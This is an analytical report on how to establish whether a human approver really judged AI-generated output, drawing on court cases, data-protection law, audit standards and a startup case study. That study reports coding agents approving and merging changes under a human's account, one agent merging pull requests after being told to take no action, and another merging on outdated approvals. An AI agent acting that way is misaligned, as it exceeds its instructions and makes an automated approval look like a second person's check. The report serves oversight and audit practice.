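In the visa cases, the person affected argued that the official had not considered the matter. The government made the same argument about its own letter in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case.

Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An officer named Celantano discussed payment with Pintarich and the accountant, then keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. The system produced a letter, under a deputy commissioner's name, saying the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, including interest. Celantano did not read it before it went out. Pintarich borrowed the money from his bank and paid by the deadline. In 2016 the tax office decided to cancel only part of the interest, and Pintarich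 went to court, arguing that the letter had already settled the matter.

All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, on its natural reading, accepted the lump sum in full settlement of tax and interest. Two of them still held that there had been no decision to cancel the interest, reasoning that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation of that conclusion. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), an academic commentary, notes that the majority took this test from an earlier immigration case. The judges in that case had no doubt that a tribunal member had reached a conclusion, and had to determine only when it became final.

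The evidence about Celantano's state of mind was unusually good. His note from the previous Friday recorded that Pintarich should pay the tax in full "whilst we consider the remission of general interest charged". He also believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so much interest. He testified that he had made no decision on the request, and his later conduct was consistent with this account. The majority acknowledged that the outcome might seem unfair and might make people unsure whether to rely on official letters, but thought such cases would probably be rare.

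Justice Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the resulting act as a decision. Pintarich would have won on that test, because Celantano had the authority, was handling the request, and deliberately caused the letter to go out. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He argued that letting an agency disown such a letter because it didn't match what the officer thought would upset basic principles of administrative law. Kerr also doubted that the problem would stay rare, given how many decisions already combined human work with automated systems. Some Australian statutes let a computer program make decisions that stand as the agency's own.

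Both opinions have force because they address different needs. A taxpayer who receives an official letter has to know whether to rely on it, which favours Kerr's outward test. Only the majority's test addresses what happened in the officer's mind, and a drill examines the same question about an approver. The people running a drill can report that the manager at the payments firm formed no view of the new fraud rule without deciding whether the rule validly took effect.

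The majority's test also requires only some conclusion, not substantive judgement. Celantano had reached a conclusion, but he meant to put off the question of interest, and the letter said otherwise. A manager who presses "approve" on an unread rule means to approve it, and so might pass this test. The trial judge in *Pintarich* had required deliberation, assessment or analysis aimed at deciding the request, which is closer to what a drill tests for.

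### A judge who copied

In 2009 a Canadian judge awarded C$4 million to a mother and her son, Eric Cojocaru, who had suffered brain damage at birth. According to ABlawg, a law blog, the judge copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the plaintiffs' written submissions. He wrote 40 in his own words and mixed his words with theirs in the other seven.

The hospital and medical staff appealed. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) recounts that two of the three appeal judges ordered a new trial. They regarded copying on this scale as evidence cogent enough to displace the presumption that judges act with integrity and impartiality. The third judge dissented.

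In 2013, the Supreme Court of Canada sided with the dissenter. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) explains that copying a party's submissions, with or without attribution, is not enough on its own to overturn a judgment. According to Ontario Insurance Law (2013), an appeal court should intervene only if a reasonable person would think that the judge had not actually considered the issues. The burden of showing this is heavy. vLex's *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre et al* reproduces a passage in which an Alberta court later cited the case for the rule that the presumption of impartiality "is not easily displaced".

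The judgment stood mainly because of the part the judge had not copied. He had rejected some of the plaintiffs' key submissions, which the Supreme Court treated as a sign of independent thought, according to the case summary by Global Health Rights. The court also found that the reasons, read as a whole, dealt with both sides' arguments and reached a conclusion on each main issue.

This suggests looking for corrections in an evidence packet. If the manager accepted most of the agent's 900 lines but sent back one threshold with an explanation, the correction is good evidence that the manager understood at least that part, and weaker evidence that they understood the rest. The absence of corrections is harder to interpret, because a sound proposal may not need any. The manager may also have seen only what the agent supplied, whereas a judge has sat through a trial with lawyers on both sides.

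The Supreme Court found that the judge had decided the case himself, but it still thought much of the result was wrong. After reviewing the merits, it left only one of the defendants liable.

### Token involvement under European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, including for explicit consent. The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process and call the result a human decision.

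Europe's data-protection authorities wrote in their *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, revised in February 2018, that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight has to be meaningful, not "just a token gesture", and the person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, companies should also identify and record the degree of human involvement when they assess the risks of the processing. These requirements come close to the first three conditions for substantive judgement, though the guidelines do not bind courts.

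The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to Uber in April 2023. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged possible fraud. The company said that members of a specialist risk team had investigated and made the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal judges disagreed because Uber had not adequately explained what the employees had contributed or what qualifications and knowledge they had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers first. The judges concluded that the limited human intervention was little more than a symbolic act.

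The ruling concerned the evidence about those drivers and did not establish that every Uber review was a formality. Uber could point to a team and a procedure, but the judges wanted to know what team members had done in these cases. A company would leave the same gap in a drill if it described its approval policy without showing how the approver applied it to the change.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that Article 22 can apply to a step before the lender's decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a woman credit, and when she asked SCHUFA about its data on her, the agency disclosed her score but withheld much of the method as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision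 if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led lenders to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

The SCHUFA test depends on how much the score determines the outcome, which can be established from the lender's practice without knowing what a loan officer was thinking. But a pattern across many loans cannot show whether one officer studied one application, because an officer might examine a file carefully at a lender that generally follows the score. For a drill, *SCHUFA* shows that the real choice may be made before the recorded approval, but applying its test does not replace examining that approval.

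### Newer definitions of human involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The Act does not list what a reviewer must do, but ministers can specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful. The Act also allows more decisions to be fully automated than before, subject to safeguards such as a right to contest the result and obtain human intervention. Companies may therefore have less reason to claim that a person decided.

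California's definition is more specific. The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant matters such as lending, housing, employment and healthcare. Technology substantially replaces a person when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must:

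- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. This definition is the easiest of the legal tests here to turn into drill questions, because it requires the person to actually do the analysis as well as be able to do it. A manager with ample authority and training who never opened the new rule would fail the analysis requirement. The definition doesn't require the person to reach any particular conclusion, or require evidence that they would have refused something worse.

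Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or override it. The design must also let those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 12 requires the systems to be able to log events automatically, and these organisations must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

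For most high-risk systems, these articles do not require a record of what the overseer thought or even looked at. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera against a database. Two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the logs must identify them. Even these logs would show only who verified the match, not how carefully they did it.

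The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). Even then, the duties would probably not cover the payments firm's rule, because the Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit assessment. The privacy laws cover decisions about individuals, so they would seldom apply to approving a code change, though they might apply to using that code to refuse someone a loan.

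### Signing in bulk

Two American controversies involved people who signed far more decisions than they could have examined. The first emerged in 2010. To foreclose on a home through the courts, lenders often had to file an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirmed the debt from personal knowledge or from the lender's records. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he had signed thousands of these a month without personal knowledge of the facts in them. Other companies were found to have similar practices, which the press called "robo-signing". In 2012 five of the largest mortgage servicers reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over this and other misconduct. They also agreed to base affidavits on a review of the relevant records.

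The affidavits were easier to condemn than a careless software approval would be, because the signer was also stating what he knew. That statement was false even if the borrower owed every dollar. A manager who clicks the button in the payments firm's system makes no such statement unless the firm adds one. If the firm required managers to tick a box confirming that they had "read and tested this change", a drill could check that statement directly, but managers might come to tick the box as automatically as Stephan signed.

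The other controversy involved the health insurer Cigna. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) described a system called PxDx, which flagged claims where the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses. Company doctors then signed the denials. According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that doctors could sign 50 denials at a time.

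Cigna disputed the account. It said that PxDx was simple sorting technology, not AI, that it sped up payment for common, relatively inexpensive procedures, and that it did not deny care because patients had already been treated by the time of the review. These points concern how much harm the process caused and whether the sorting was sensible, but they don't show that a doctor considered any particular patient's claim. Cigna could more plausibly argue that the medical judgement went into the list of diagnoses and that the signature only applied it. If so, somebody judged a policy rather than each claim, like a manager who accepts every change that passes a set of checks.

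### Where the tests agree and conflict

None of these authorities treats a signature as conclusive proof that someone considered the matter. In the 1936 *Morgan* opinion, the court did not accept a recital as conclusive, and the Dutch judges were not satisfied by Uber's description of its review team. Most of the tests also allow help from assistants or software, as long as the person deciding can use that help and still reach a different result. On these points, the law supports the purpose of a drill.

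The sharpest conflict is over who has to prove that a person considered the matter. Canadian and American courts presume that a judge or official did, and an Australian applicant has to prove that a minister did not. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so a company that relies on human review has to produce evidence of it. If a record shows only a name and fifty seconds of review, an official's order might therefore stand because the challenger had proved too little, while a company with the same record might fail to show that its reviewer had done anything meaningful.

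Courts also differ on whether to ask the person how they reached a decision. Under the 1941 *Morgan* ruling, they should not, although the 1938 ruling had relied on the Secretary's candid answers, and the outcome in *Pintarich* depended partly on an officer's testimony about his own state of mind. American courts are reluctant to ask because courts and agencies must respect each other's independence. This reason hardly applies inside a payments firm, where the manager answers to the board, which may ask how the manager reached a decision. It applies more strongly if the approver is a judge or an official with similar duties, so a public body should establish whether the law allows it to question such a person before doing so in a drill.

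A firm does not have to adopt either presumption. Its internal inquiry can report that the evidence is inconclusive, much as auditors who lack evidence that a control worked do not assume that it did. A court has to rule for one side even on inconclusive evidence, and the burden of proof determines which. The inquiry's finding does not make the approval legally invalid, and a court that starts from the presumption of regularity might well uphold a public official's approval on the same evidence.

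## How auditors test a review control

Auditors have a practical reason to distrust signatures, because they must say whether a company's controls work, and many controls consist of a manager looking at something and signing it. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires public companies to annually assess their internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep their published accounts reliable. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also report on that assessment. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees these auditors, sets the rules for this work in *AS 2201*.

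In October 2013, PCAOB staff issued an alert, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, because inspectors kept finding the same faults. It reports that in 46 of 309 audits covered by the 2010 inspections (15%), the firm had too little evidence for its opinion on internal control. One frequent failure was weak testing of "management review controls", in which a manager typically compares recorded figures with expected ones and investigates significant differences. The staff wrote that confirming someone signed off on such a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness".

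Suppose again that a careful reviewer signs only the 95 sound changes in every 100, while a careless one signs them all. If someone starts out thinking the reviewer is equally likely to be either, seeing one signature should lower their estimate of the chance that the reviewer is careful from 50% to 95/195, or about 49%.

The alert is staff guidance and does not establish rules. It cites "Auditing Standard No. 5", which the board later renumbered AS 2201, according to amendments on file with the SEC, the US securities regulator. An amended version takes effect on 15 December 2026, but it changes only one paragraph on planning and adds one new paragraph, so the requirements on testing controls do not change. The alert and the standard both predate generative AI. According to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026), the board planned a research project this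 year on whether it needs to respond to the growing use of technology-based tools by auditors and the companies they audit. Neither text binds a payments firm approving a fraud rule, but a drill can borrow their methods.

### Inquiry, observation, inspection and re-performance

The PCAOB standard names four ways to test a control and ranks them by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and re-performance.

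Inquiry means asking people. An auditor could ask the manager at the payments firm how they reviewed the new rule, which results they looked at and what would have made them refuse it. The answers can show what the manager understands. But under the standard, inquiry alone cannot support a conclusion about whether a control is effective. The answers come from the person whose work is in doubt, and a manager who never opened the rule may describe the firm's review procedure as fluently as one who followed it. Asking the manager's director adds little if the director knows only what the manager reported.

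Under the standard, auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. A reviewer's statement that "I never opened it" may therefore be nearly enough to conclude that the control is not working, while "I read all of it" needs support from other evidence. The standard allows auditors to rely on inquiry alone only when they have already tested the control earlier in the year, the risk is low, and they just need to update the result.

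Observation means watching someone perform the control. An auditor who sat beside the manager during the next review would learn whether the manager opens the code, runs the rule on past payments and understands the results. This shows what the manager can do, but it is only background evidence about an earlier approval, because the manager may have worked differently then and people are presumably more careful with an auditor in the room.

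Inspection means examining documents, and it is more useful when they record the reviewer's work and not just a signature. In an example from the PCAOB alert, the auditor reads summaries of the meetings where reviewers discussed their findings and looks at the information they had. The equivalent for the fraud rule might be an annotated copy, the results of a query the manager ran, or a message asking the fraud team why small payments now go through. A missing document is harder to interpret, because the PCAOB standard allows for controls that leave no documents. Under the standard, inquiry combined with observation, informal records or re-performance might be enough in smaller companies.

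Re-performance means doing the review again and comparing the results. Auditors keep this separate from checking whether the outcome was right. If they find no errors in the accounts, they may not conclude from this that a control works, because there may have been none for it to catch. At the payments firm, measuring fraud losses under the new rule would test the rule rather than the manager's review. To re-perform the review, a competent tester would take the material the manager had, note what should be questioned, and check whether the manager had questioned it.

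Suppose the tester sees within ten minutes that the rule releases every payment from a new account, and the manager raised no objection. The manager may not have looked, may have looked and missed it, or may have seen it and accepted it. Each of these counts against the control, but only the first means that the manager formed no view of the change. If the tester finds nothing to question, the manager's silence doesn't show whether the review was careful, since careful and careless managers would both have approved the change without comment.

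For this reason a drill should take over the four methods without taking over their ranking. The ranking concerns evidence that a control works, whereas a drill asks what one person thought. A message the manager sent before approving the rule, asking why payments from month-old accounts now pass, says more about the manager's own thinking than a tester's flawless repetition of the review does. (The order in which a drill uses the methods is a separate matter again, since showing an approver the records can change what the approver remembers.)

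Auditors already use an exercise that resembles a drill, called a "walkthrough". As the standard describes it, an auditor follows a single transaction from its origin through the company's systems into the financial records, using the same documents and software as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks the people involved what they understand the procedure to require. A walkthrough usually combines all four methods, and when the risk is low enough, it may be sufficient evidence that a control operated. But its main purpose is to understand the process and find points where a control is missing or badly designed, so it may give little attention to how one approver judged one item.

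Under the standard, auditors also should not use testing done by people with low objectivity, however competent they are. The alert adds that testers are less objective if they report to those responsible for the control. A fraud analyst who reports to the manager therefore should not test the manager's review, even if the analyst is the person best able to repeat it.

### How precise a review is

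Even a sincere review may be too coarse to catch the errors that matter. Auditors judge a review control's precision by whether it would prevent, or detect in time, errors large enough to make the accounts materially wrong.

The PCAOB alert illustrates this with a company that has four similar branches. Every month, each branch's controller compares expenses such as salaries and utilities with last year's figures and with the forecast. The controller investigates any difference above a threshold set by the chief financial officer, and the two discuss the results. In an invented example, the forecast for utilities is $40,000, the threshold is $5,000 and the ledger shows $52,000. The controller investigates the $12,000 difference and finds that somebody entered a bill twice. Without the forecast, $52,000 might have looked normal, and if the threshold had been $15,000, the controller would not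 have investigated. If the controller had compared only total expenses for the whole company, a saving elsewhere could have hidden the error.

The auditor in the example assesses whether last year's figures and the forecast are a sensible basis for expectations, whether the threshold is low enough to catch errors that would be material alone or together, and whether the reviewers are competent and review often enough. For selected months, the auditor then repeats the comparison with the information the controller used, and checks whether the controller found the same differences and what came of them.

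The requirement to have an expectation is the most demanding one for a person approving AI output. A manager who opens the agent's rule with no idea of what it should do has nothing to compare it with. If a test run shows that the rule would hold 150 payments a day, that figure looks reasonable until the manager recalls that the old rule held 500 and that the fraud team asked for a modest reduction. The manager does not need to have formed the expectation beforehand. The branch controllers take theirs from a forecast and last year's accounts, and the manager could take one from the old rule's results or from the request that led to the change. But the expectation has to come from somewhere other than the agent's answer, because an agent that misread the request may also describe the misreading as the goal, and the rule will then match that description.

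A reviewer also needs a threshold for asking questions. Probably few organisations have told reviewers how far an AI-generated change may depart from expectations before they must look into it, so a drill may find that the reviewer had no threshold. This is a flaw in the control's design, and it makes it harder to interpret why a reviewer asked no questions, because nobody can say which differences should have prompted one.

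The level of detail in the review also matters. Suppose the old rule held 500 payments a day, 200 from new accounts and 300 from established customers. The new rule also holds 500, but only 20 are from new accounts and 480 are from established customers. A manager who compared the new total with the expected 500 would find no difference. The manager would need to compare the numbers by account type, because the rule was meant to stop fraud from new accounts, among other risks.

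Another factor in the alert is the purpose of the review. A procedure meant to prevent or detect errors is generally more precise than one that only identifies and explains differences. This distinction matters more with AI systems than with spreadsheets, because an AI agent can produce a plausible explanation for almost anything. A manager who notices a drop in held payments from new accounts, asks the agent why, and accepts a fluent answer has explained the difference without finding out whether it is an error. Consistency is also a factor, because a review that people perform sporadically is less precise than one they perform routinely. This is a problem for an overloaded approver who studies some changes and glances at the rest.

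To test whether a review control operated, the auditor looks for evidence of how the reviewer found and investigated significant differences, what the reviewer concluded, and whether anyone corrected the errors. A review that found nothing may leave little or no such evidence, so silent approvals are hard to test. The auditor can partly overcome this problem by repeating the comparison, which is called re-performance. If the auditor finds a difference well above the threshold and nothing suggests that the reviewer pursued it, the review failed in that instance.

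### The report the reviewer relied on

A review control depends on the accuracy and completeness of the information the reviewer uses. If a control uses system-generated data or reports, the PCAOB staff expect the auditor to test both the control and the controls over the completeness and accuracy of that information. Inspectors found that some audit firms had not tested the logic of the queries that pulled data into a report. Others had relied on general controls over a company's systems, even though those controls did not cover the customised query that produced the report.

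An AI-written summary of an AI-generated change is a report in this sense. It is complete if it mentions every alteration that could matter, and accurate if what it mentions is correct. An approver may not know that such a report is involved. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which speaks for US audit firms, warns of "invisible AI" inside everyday business software and says these tools are changing how companies route and review work and what the evidence looks like.

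A tester who has checked an ordinary report's query and the controls over changes to it has reason to trust later reports, because the query's fixed logic treats each month's data the same way. Summaries are harder to test in this respect, because a language model may describe a change well one day and leave out the important part of a similar change the next. A good record over 200 summaries shows that omissions are rare, but the summary the manager read could still be incomplete.

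This matters less in a drill, because there is only one summary to check. If the firm kept the exact text the manager saw, a tester can compare it with the 900 lines and list what the summary left out. An omission counts against the manager only if the summary was their sole view of the change. Even if the summary is complete and accurate, someone still has to establish that the manager read it.

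### COSO's guidance on generative AI

Much American practice on internal control follows a framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body funded by five accounting and auditing associations. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (February 2026) applies that framework to AI. The guidance has no legal force. Its central advice is to treat AI output as a claim that needs evidence. It also says that human checking should be proportionate to the risk, and that when the stakes are high, organisations can guard against undue reliance on AI by keeping its assistance separate from the authoritative decision.

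The most useful part of COSO's guidance for a drill is its working definition of reliance. Management relies on an AI system when the system's output is part of the evidence that a financial-reporting control works. In COSO's example, an AI system matches accounting entries to supporting documents. Management relies on the system if a manager approves the posting using only its output, but not if the system merely suggests matches and the person responsible for the control redoes all or a sample of them and documents the review. (COSO calls this "re-performing" the match. The reviewer is repeating the AI system's task, whereas an auditor who re-performs a control repeats the reviewer's.) Reliance calls for stronger evidence, including a record of the prompt, configuration and model version, the reason for any sampling, and an explanation of how people resolved exceptions.

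COSO's distinction depends on what the reviewer used, which the recorded approval does not show. A firm may classify its fraud-rule process as "no reliance" because its procedure requires managers to test each rule themselves. If the manager read only the summary, the firm was relying on the AI system and should have kept more evidence under COSO's standard. A drill can therefore show that a firm has misclassified a whole process.

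The guidance lists several ways to gain assurance over AI output. One is human review, which can range from redoing all of the system's work to sampling exceptions. An organisation can also test the system on prepared cases, compare it with other models, monitor its output for anomalies, or commission an outside review. These other methods mainly test the AI system. Agreement between two models may be a good reason to think the fraud rule is sound, but it is not evidence that the manager had formed an opinion of the rule.

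For forecasts, analyses and other output that involves judgement, COSO asks for qualified reviewers, citations for all material output, a record of disagreement among reviewers, and a later comparison of forecasts with actual outcomes. For summaries, it recommends checking that the sources are current and complete. In one of its examples, a marketing team's AI system kept producing summaries after a data source had stopped updating, and the summaries omitted a major competitor's new product. A reviewer who only checked each sentence against its citation would have missed the omission.

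For judgement-heavy output, COSO suggests measuring the percentage of decisions with reviewer sign-off, which is hard to reconcile with the PCAOB staff's view of signatures. The measure can expose a failure, since a rate of 80% would mean that a fifth of decisions skipped a required step, but the rate could be 100% even if nobody had read anything. For summaries, COSO also suggests counting how many needed correction during review. This is better evidence of whether reviewers engage with the text, although a low count could mean either good summaries or inattentive reviewers.

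The accounting firm EY reads COSO's guidance as requiring real-time evidence of how AI shapes people's judgements. COSO itself asks only for documentation that shows what somebody evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, and it warns against so much paperwork that AI no longer saves any work. A firm could follow all of that advice and still be unable to say what its manager thought of the rule.

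### Figures and matters of discretion

These methods come from financial reporting and may not work as well elsewhere. An auditor who doubts an expense figure can add up the invoices, but no calculation can settle how much inconvenience to honest customers is worth a given reduction in fraud. If competent managers would answer that question differently, a tester who repeats the review and reaches a different answer has shown only that the tester and the original reviewer disagree.

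The PCAOB alert itself supports the doubt to some extent. Its branch example concerns routine, predictable expenses, and the staff caution that for complex or less predictable items, comparison with a budget may not be precise enough on its own. The auditor may then need to test a combination of controls. For a complex tax calculation, these might be an overall review by someone with the necessary authority and competence and separate controls over key parts of the calculation. The fraud rule could work in the same way. Only the manager would exercise discretion, in deciding whether to let more small payments through. An engineer would check that the code does what the manager decided, and a test on past payments would show the effect.

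Accounting also involves more judgment than the objection suggests. Some assets have no market price, so companies have to estimate their value. The alert mentions a case in which an audit firm's specialist concluded that a company's valuations were outside a reasonable range because they rested on unsupported assumptions. The specialist did not need a single correct value to reach that conclusion. A tester can similarly ask whether a competent person could defend a discretionary approval, and what support the approver had for the assumptions behind it. However, a wide range of defensible decisions excludes very little, and most careless approvals of sound proposals will fall inside it.

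Re-performance therefore carries over best to the factual parts of a decision. Testers should agree on how many payments the rule releases, or on whether an AI-written case summary omits a document. For the parts that depend on judgment, they can compare considerations instead of answers. Two recruiters may reasonably prefer different candidates, but both would need to know that the AI summary left out one candidate's most recent job. If the recruiter who approved the ranking never learned of the omission, the tester has found a gap in the review without having to decide who deserved the job.

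Another difference is that an auditor following the PCAOB standard is working towards an opinion on a company's internal control as a whole, and an individual control can count as effective without operating perfectly every time. How the manager handled one rule would therefore not prove by itself whether the firm's approval step is effective. The number of approvals a tester must examine to decide that is a matter of sampling. Under the standard, the severity of a weakness depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss an error, and on how large that error could be, so a rule approved unread can point to a serious weakness even if it caused no losses.

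## What system records can establish

Most of an evidence packet consists of records that software produced for other purposes. The system requires an approval entry before it will merge a change, and engineers use the test log to find out why tests fail. Nobody designed these records to show what an approver thought. A drill can still use them if whoever runs it considers what else could have produced each record and how long it will last.

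The account name and timestamp last longest but are the least informative records for an investigator, because a colleague or a script may have used the manager's login. In software teams, a coding agent may also work through a developer's login, and one company has measured how often this happened.

### Approvals at a fintech startup

In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) tried to reconstruct who had approved each change at Bashi AI, a London startup where he is the technical lead. The company, whose software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos, was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a company protects its clients' data. It had to explain how every change reached its product. Two other engineers wrote and reviewed code, while Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in parallel. Some sessions wrote code, one reviewed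 the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another merged changes. They all used Manji's account on GitHub, which hosts the company's code.

From 28 September 2026, a rule required each merge into the team's main branch (the shared version of the code) to have a passing automated test and an approval from an account other than the author's. Exceptions continued for a few days, but from 3 October the rule applied without exception.

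Manji examined all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October. He used GitHub's records to recompute whether each one's approval and passing test both came before the merge and applied to the exact revision that was merged. He retrieved every attempt at the test so a later rerun could not hide an earlier result. He then searched about 2,240 saved transcripts of agent sessions for commands that submit an approval or a merge. He matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it, within ten minutes for direct commands and within four hours for scripts that waited for tests. He checked 30 of these matches by hand, and 29 were right.

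All 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October, excluding routine bot updates, satisfied the rule. But for 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted it. From 28 September, agent sessions submitted all 86 of the pull request approvals from his account. Nearly two-thirds of the approval commands ran a script that approved a change once its tests had passed. In 57 of the 71 merges, the change also carried markers of agent authorship, so one agent had built it and another had submitted the approval. GitHub showed these as one person checking another's work.

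It does not follow that nobody judged those 71 changes. Manji had made some of the decisions himself and told a session to pass them on. He had left others to sessions with instructions to review the code critically. He kept no record of which were which. For pull requests that his account approved and merged, his sources could establish the following:

| Step | Source | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
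| Preparing the change | Markers of agent authorship; the command in a transcript that opened the request | How much an agent wrote |
| Reviewing the code | The session's own review in a transcript; the engineers' survey answers | What any person read |
| Deciding to accept | None | Whether Manji or a session decided |
| Submitting the approval | GitHub for the account; a transcript for the session | Nothing |
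| Carrying out the merge | GitHub for the account; a transcript for the session or script | Who gave the instruction |

A drill mostly concerns the second and third rows, where Manji had the least evidence. He concludes that nobody can now reconstruct the decisions.

Transcripts were still his most informative source, because without them all 86 approvals would have looked like his own. A transcript can also contain what a person typed. If the manager at the payments firm had asked an agent which customers the new rule would affect, and then told it to submit the approval, the transcript would be good evidence of a judgement. But an instruction in a transcript doesn't prove that the agent followed it. In August, one of Manji's agents merged two pull requests after being told to do research and take no action.

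Claude Code also deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji had none from before 14 September. He had none from the engineers' computers either, so he could not tell whether agents had submitted any of the 259 approvals from the engineers' accounts.

Manji's study covers one company with three engineers and about two weeks of uninterrupted enforcement. He directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, managed the two people he surveyed and used Claude to help analyse the data and draft the paper. No auditor has assessed the evidence, and the transcripts are confidential. However, the main finding goes against his own interest, because he reports that he cannot account for his own approvals. The study does not show how common the problem is elsewhere, but it shows that a company can satisfy a two-person rule on every merge without being able to say whether a second person was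 involved.

### Which revision the approval covers

Each review record in GitHub's API includes the submission time and the identifier of a commit (a saved revision of the code). An investigator can compare that identifier with the revision that went live. A match shows that the account approved the final version, but a script that always approves the latest revision would also produce a match.

Code often changes after it is approved. From 28 September, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals at Bashi AI for this reason, affecting about a quarter of the pull requests. In 29 cases, the later commit only brought in other people's work from the main branch. In 26, it added something new. In the other 51, a person or an agent had rewritten the pull request's history, and the approved commit was no longer in it. Almost all of these pull requests received a new approval before the merge.

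A hurried final approval may be a formality that follows a careful review of an almost identical version. One of Manji's engineers said that approving an unchanged diff again took "close to zero effort". The payments manager's 50-second approval might be a repeat of this sort, and an investigator could check by looking for an earlier approval that was cancelled.

GitHub cancels outdated approvals only where a team has configured it to. On 14 October, one of Manji's agents merged seven linked pull requests into one another in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next request, so the agent merged six of the seven using approvals of outdated versions. These merges were on working branches that the company's rule did not cover, and an engineer approved the combined change, 1,325 lines across 56 files, before it reached the main branch. But Manji notes that the record cannot show whether the engineer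 reviewed the combined change as closely as the earlier approvals implied each part had been reviewed.

An approval entry also has no field for conditions. On 16 October an engineer approved two changes on condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise wrongly pass as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Someone running a drill from the approvals alone would mistakenly conclude that the engineer had missed the error.

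### Time open and files viewed

The time a change was "open" may mean the time between opening the pull request and merging it, which the platform records, or the time a reviewer had the change on screen, which it usually doesn't record. The time to merge is almost useless for judging whether or how long someone read the change, because it includes finishing the code, waiting for tests and overnight breaks. At Bashi AI, the median time to merge rose from 1.0 hour to 21.7 hours after 28 September. Manji treats this as background because the testing system and the backlog changed in the same weeks.

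Time on screen is more useful. The 50 seconds in the example would have to come from the payments firm's own approval tool or server logs, and would be available only as long as the firm keeps those records. A short time suggests that the approver did not read the change then, though they may have read it elsewhere. Empty approvals do occur within seconds. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports cases of senior developers accepting each other's changes immediately to "satisfy the process". A long time is weaker evidence of care than a short time is of haste, because a manager may leave the rule open on screen while at lunch.

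Logs of the files a reviewer opened are similarly better evidence of what the reviewer did not read than of what they did. If the rule's thresholds are in one file and the manager never opened it, the manager did not read them in that tool. If the manager did open it, the log shows only that the file was on screen, perhaps while the manager scrolled down to the approval button. Some tools let reviewers tick each file as "viewed", but the tick is only the reviewer's claim.

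A person can judge a change without reading every line. Manji asked his two engineers to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they had read and understood every changed line of the agents' pull requests. One answered 3 and the other 4. The engineer who answered 3 explained that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings, often against real data, and decided whether to block the change. A file log for this engineer might contain very little, even though the engineer had reached a view. Manji points out that a person who checks an agent's findings may miss the same problems the agent missed.

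### Questions, edits and tests

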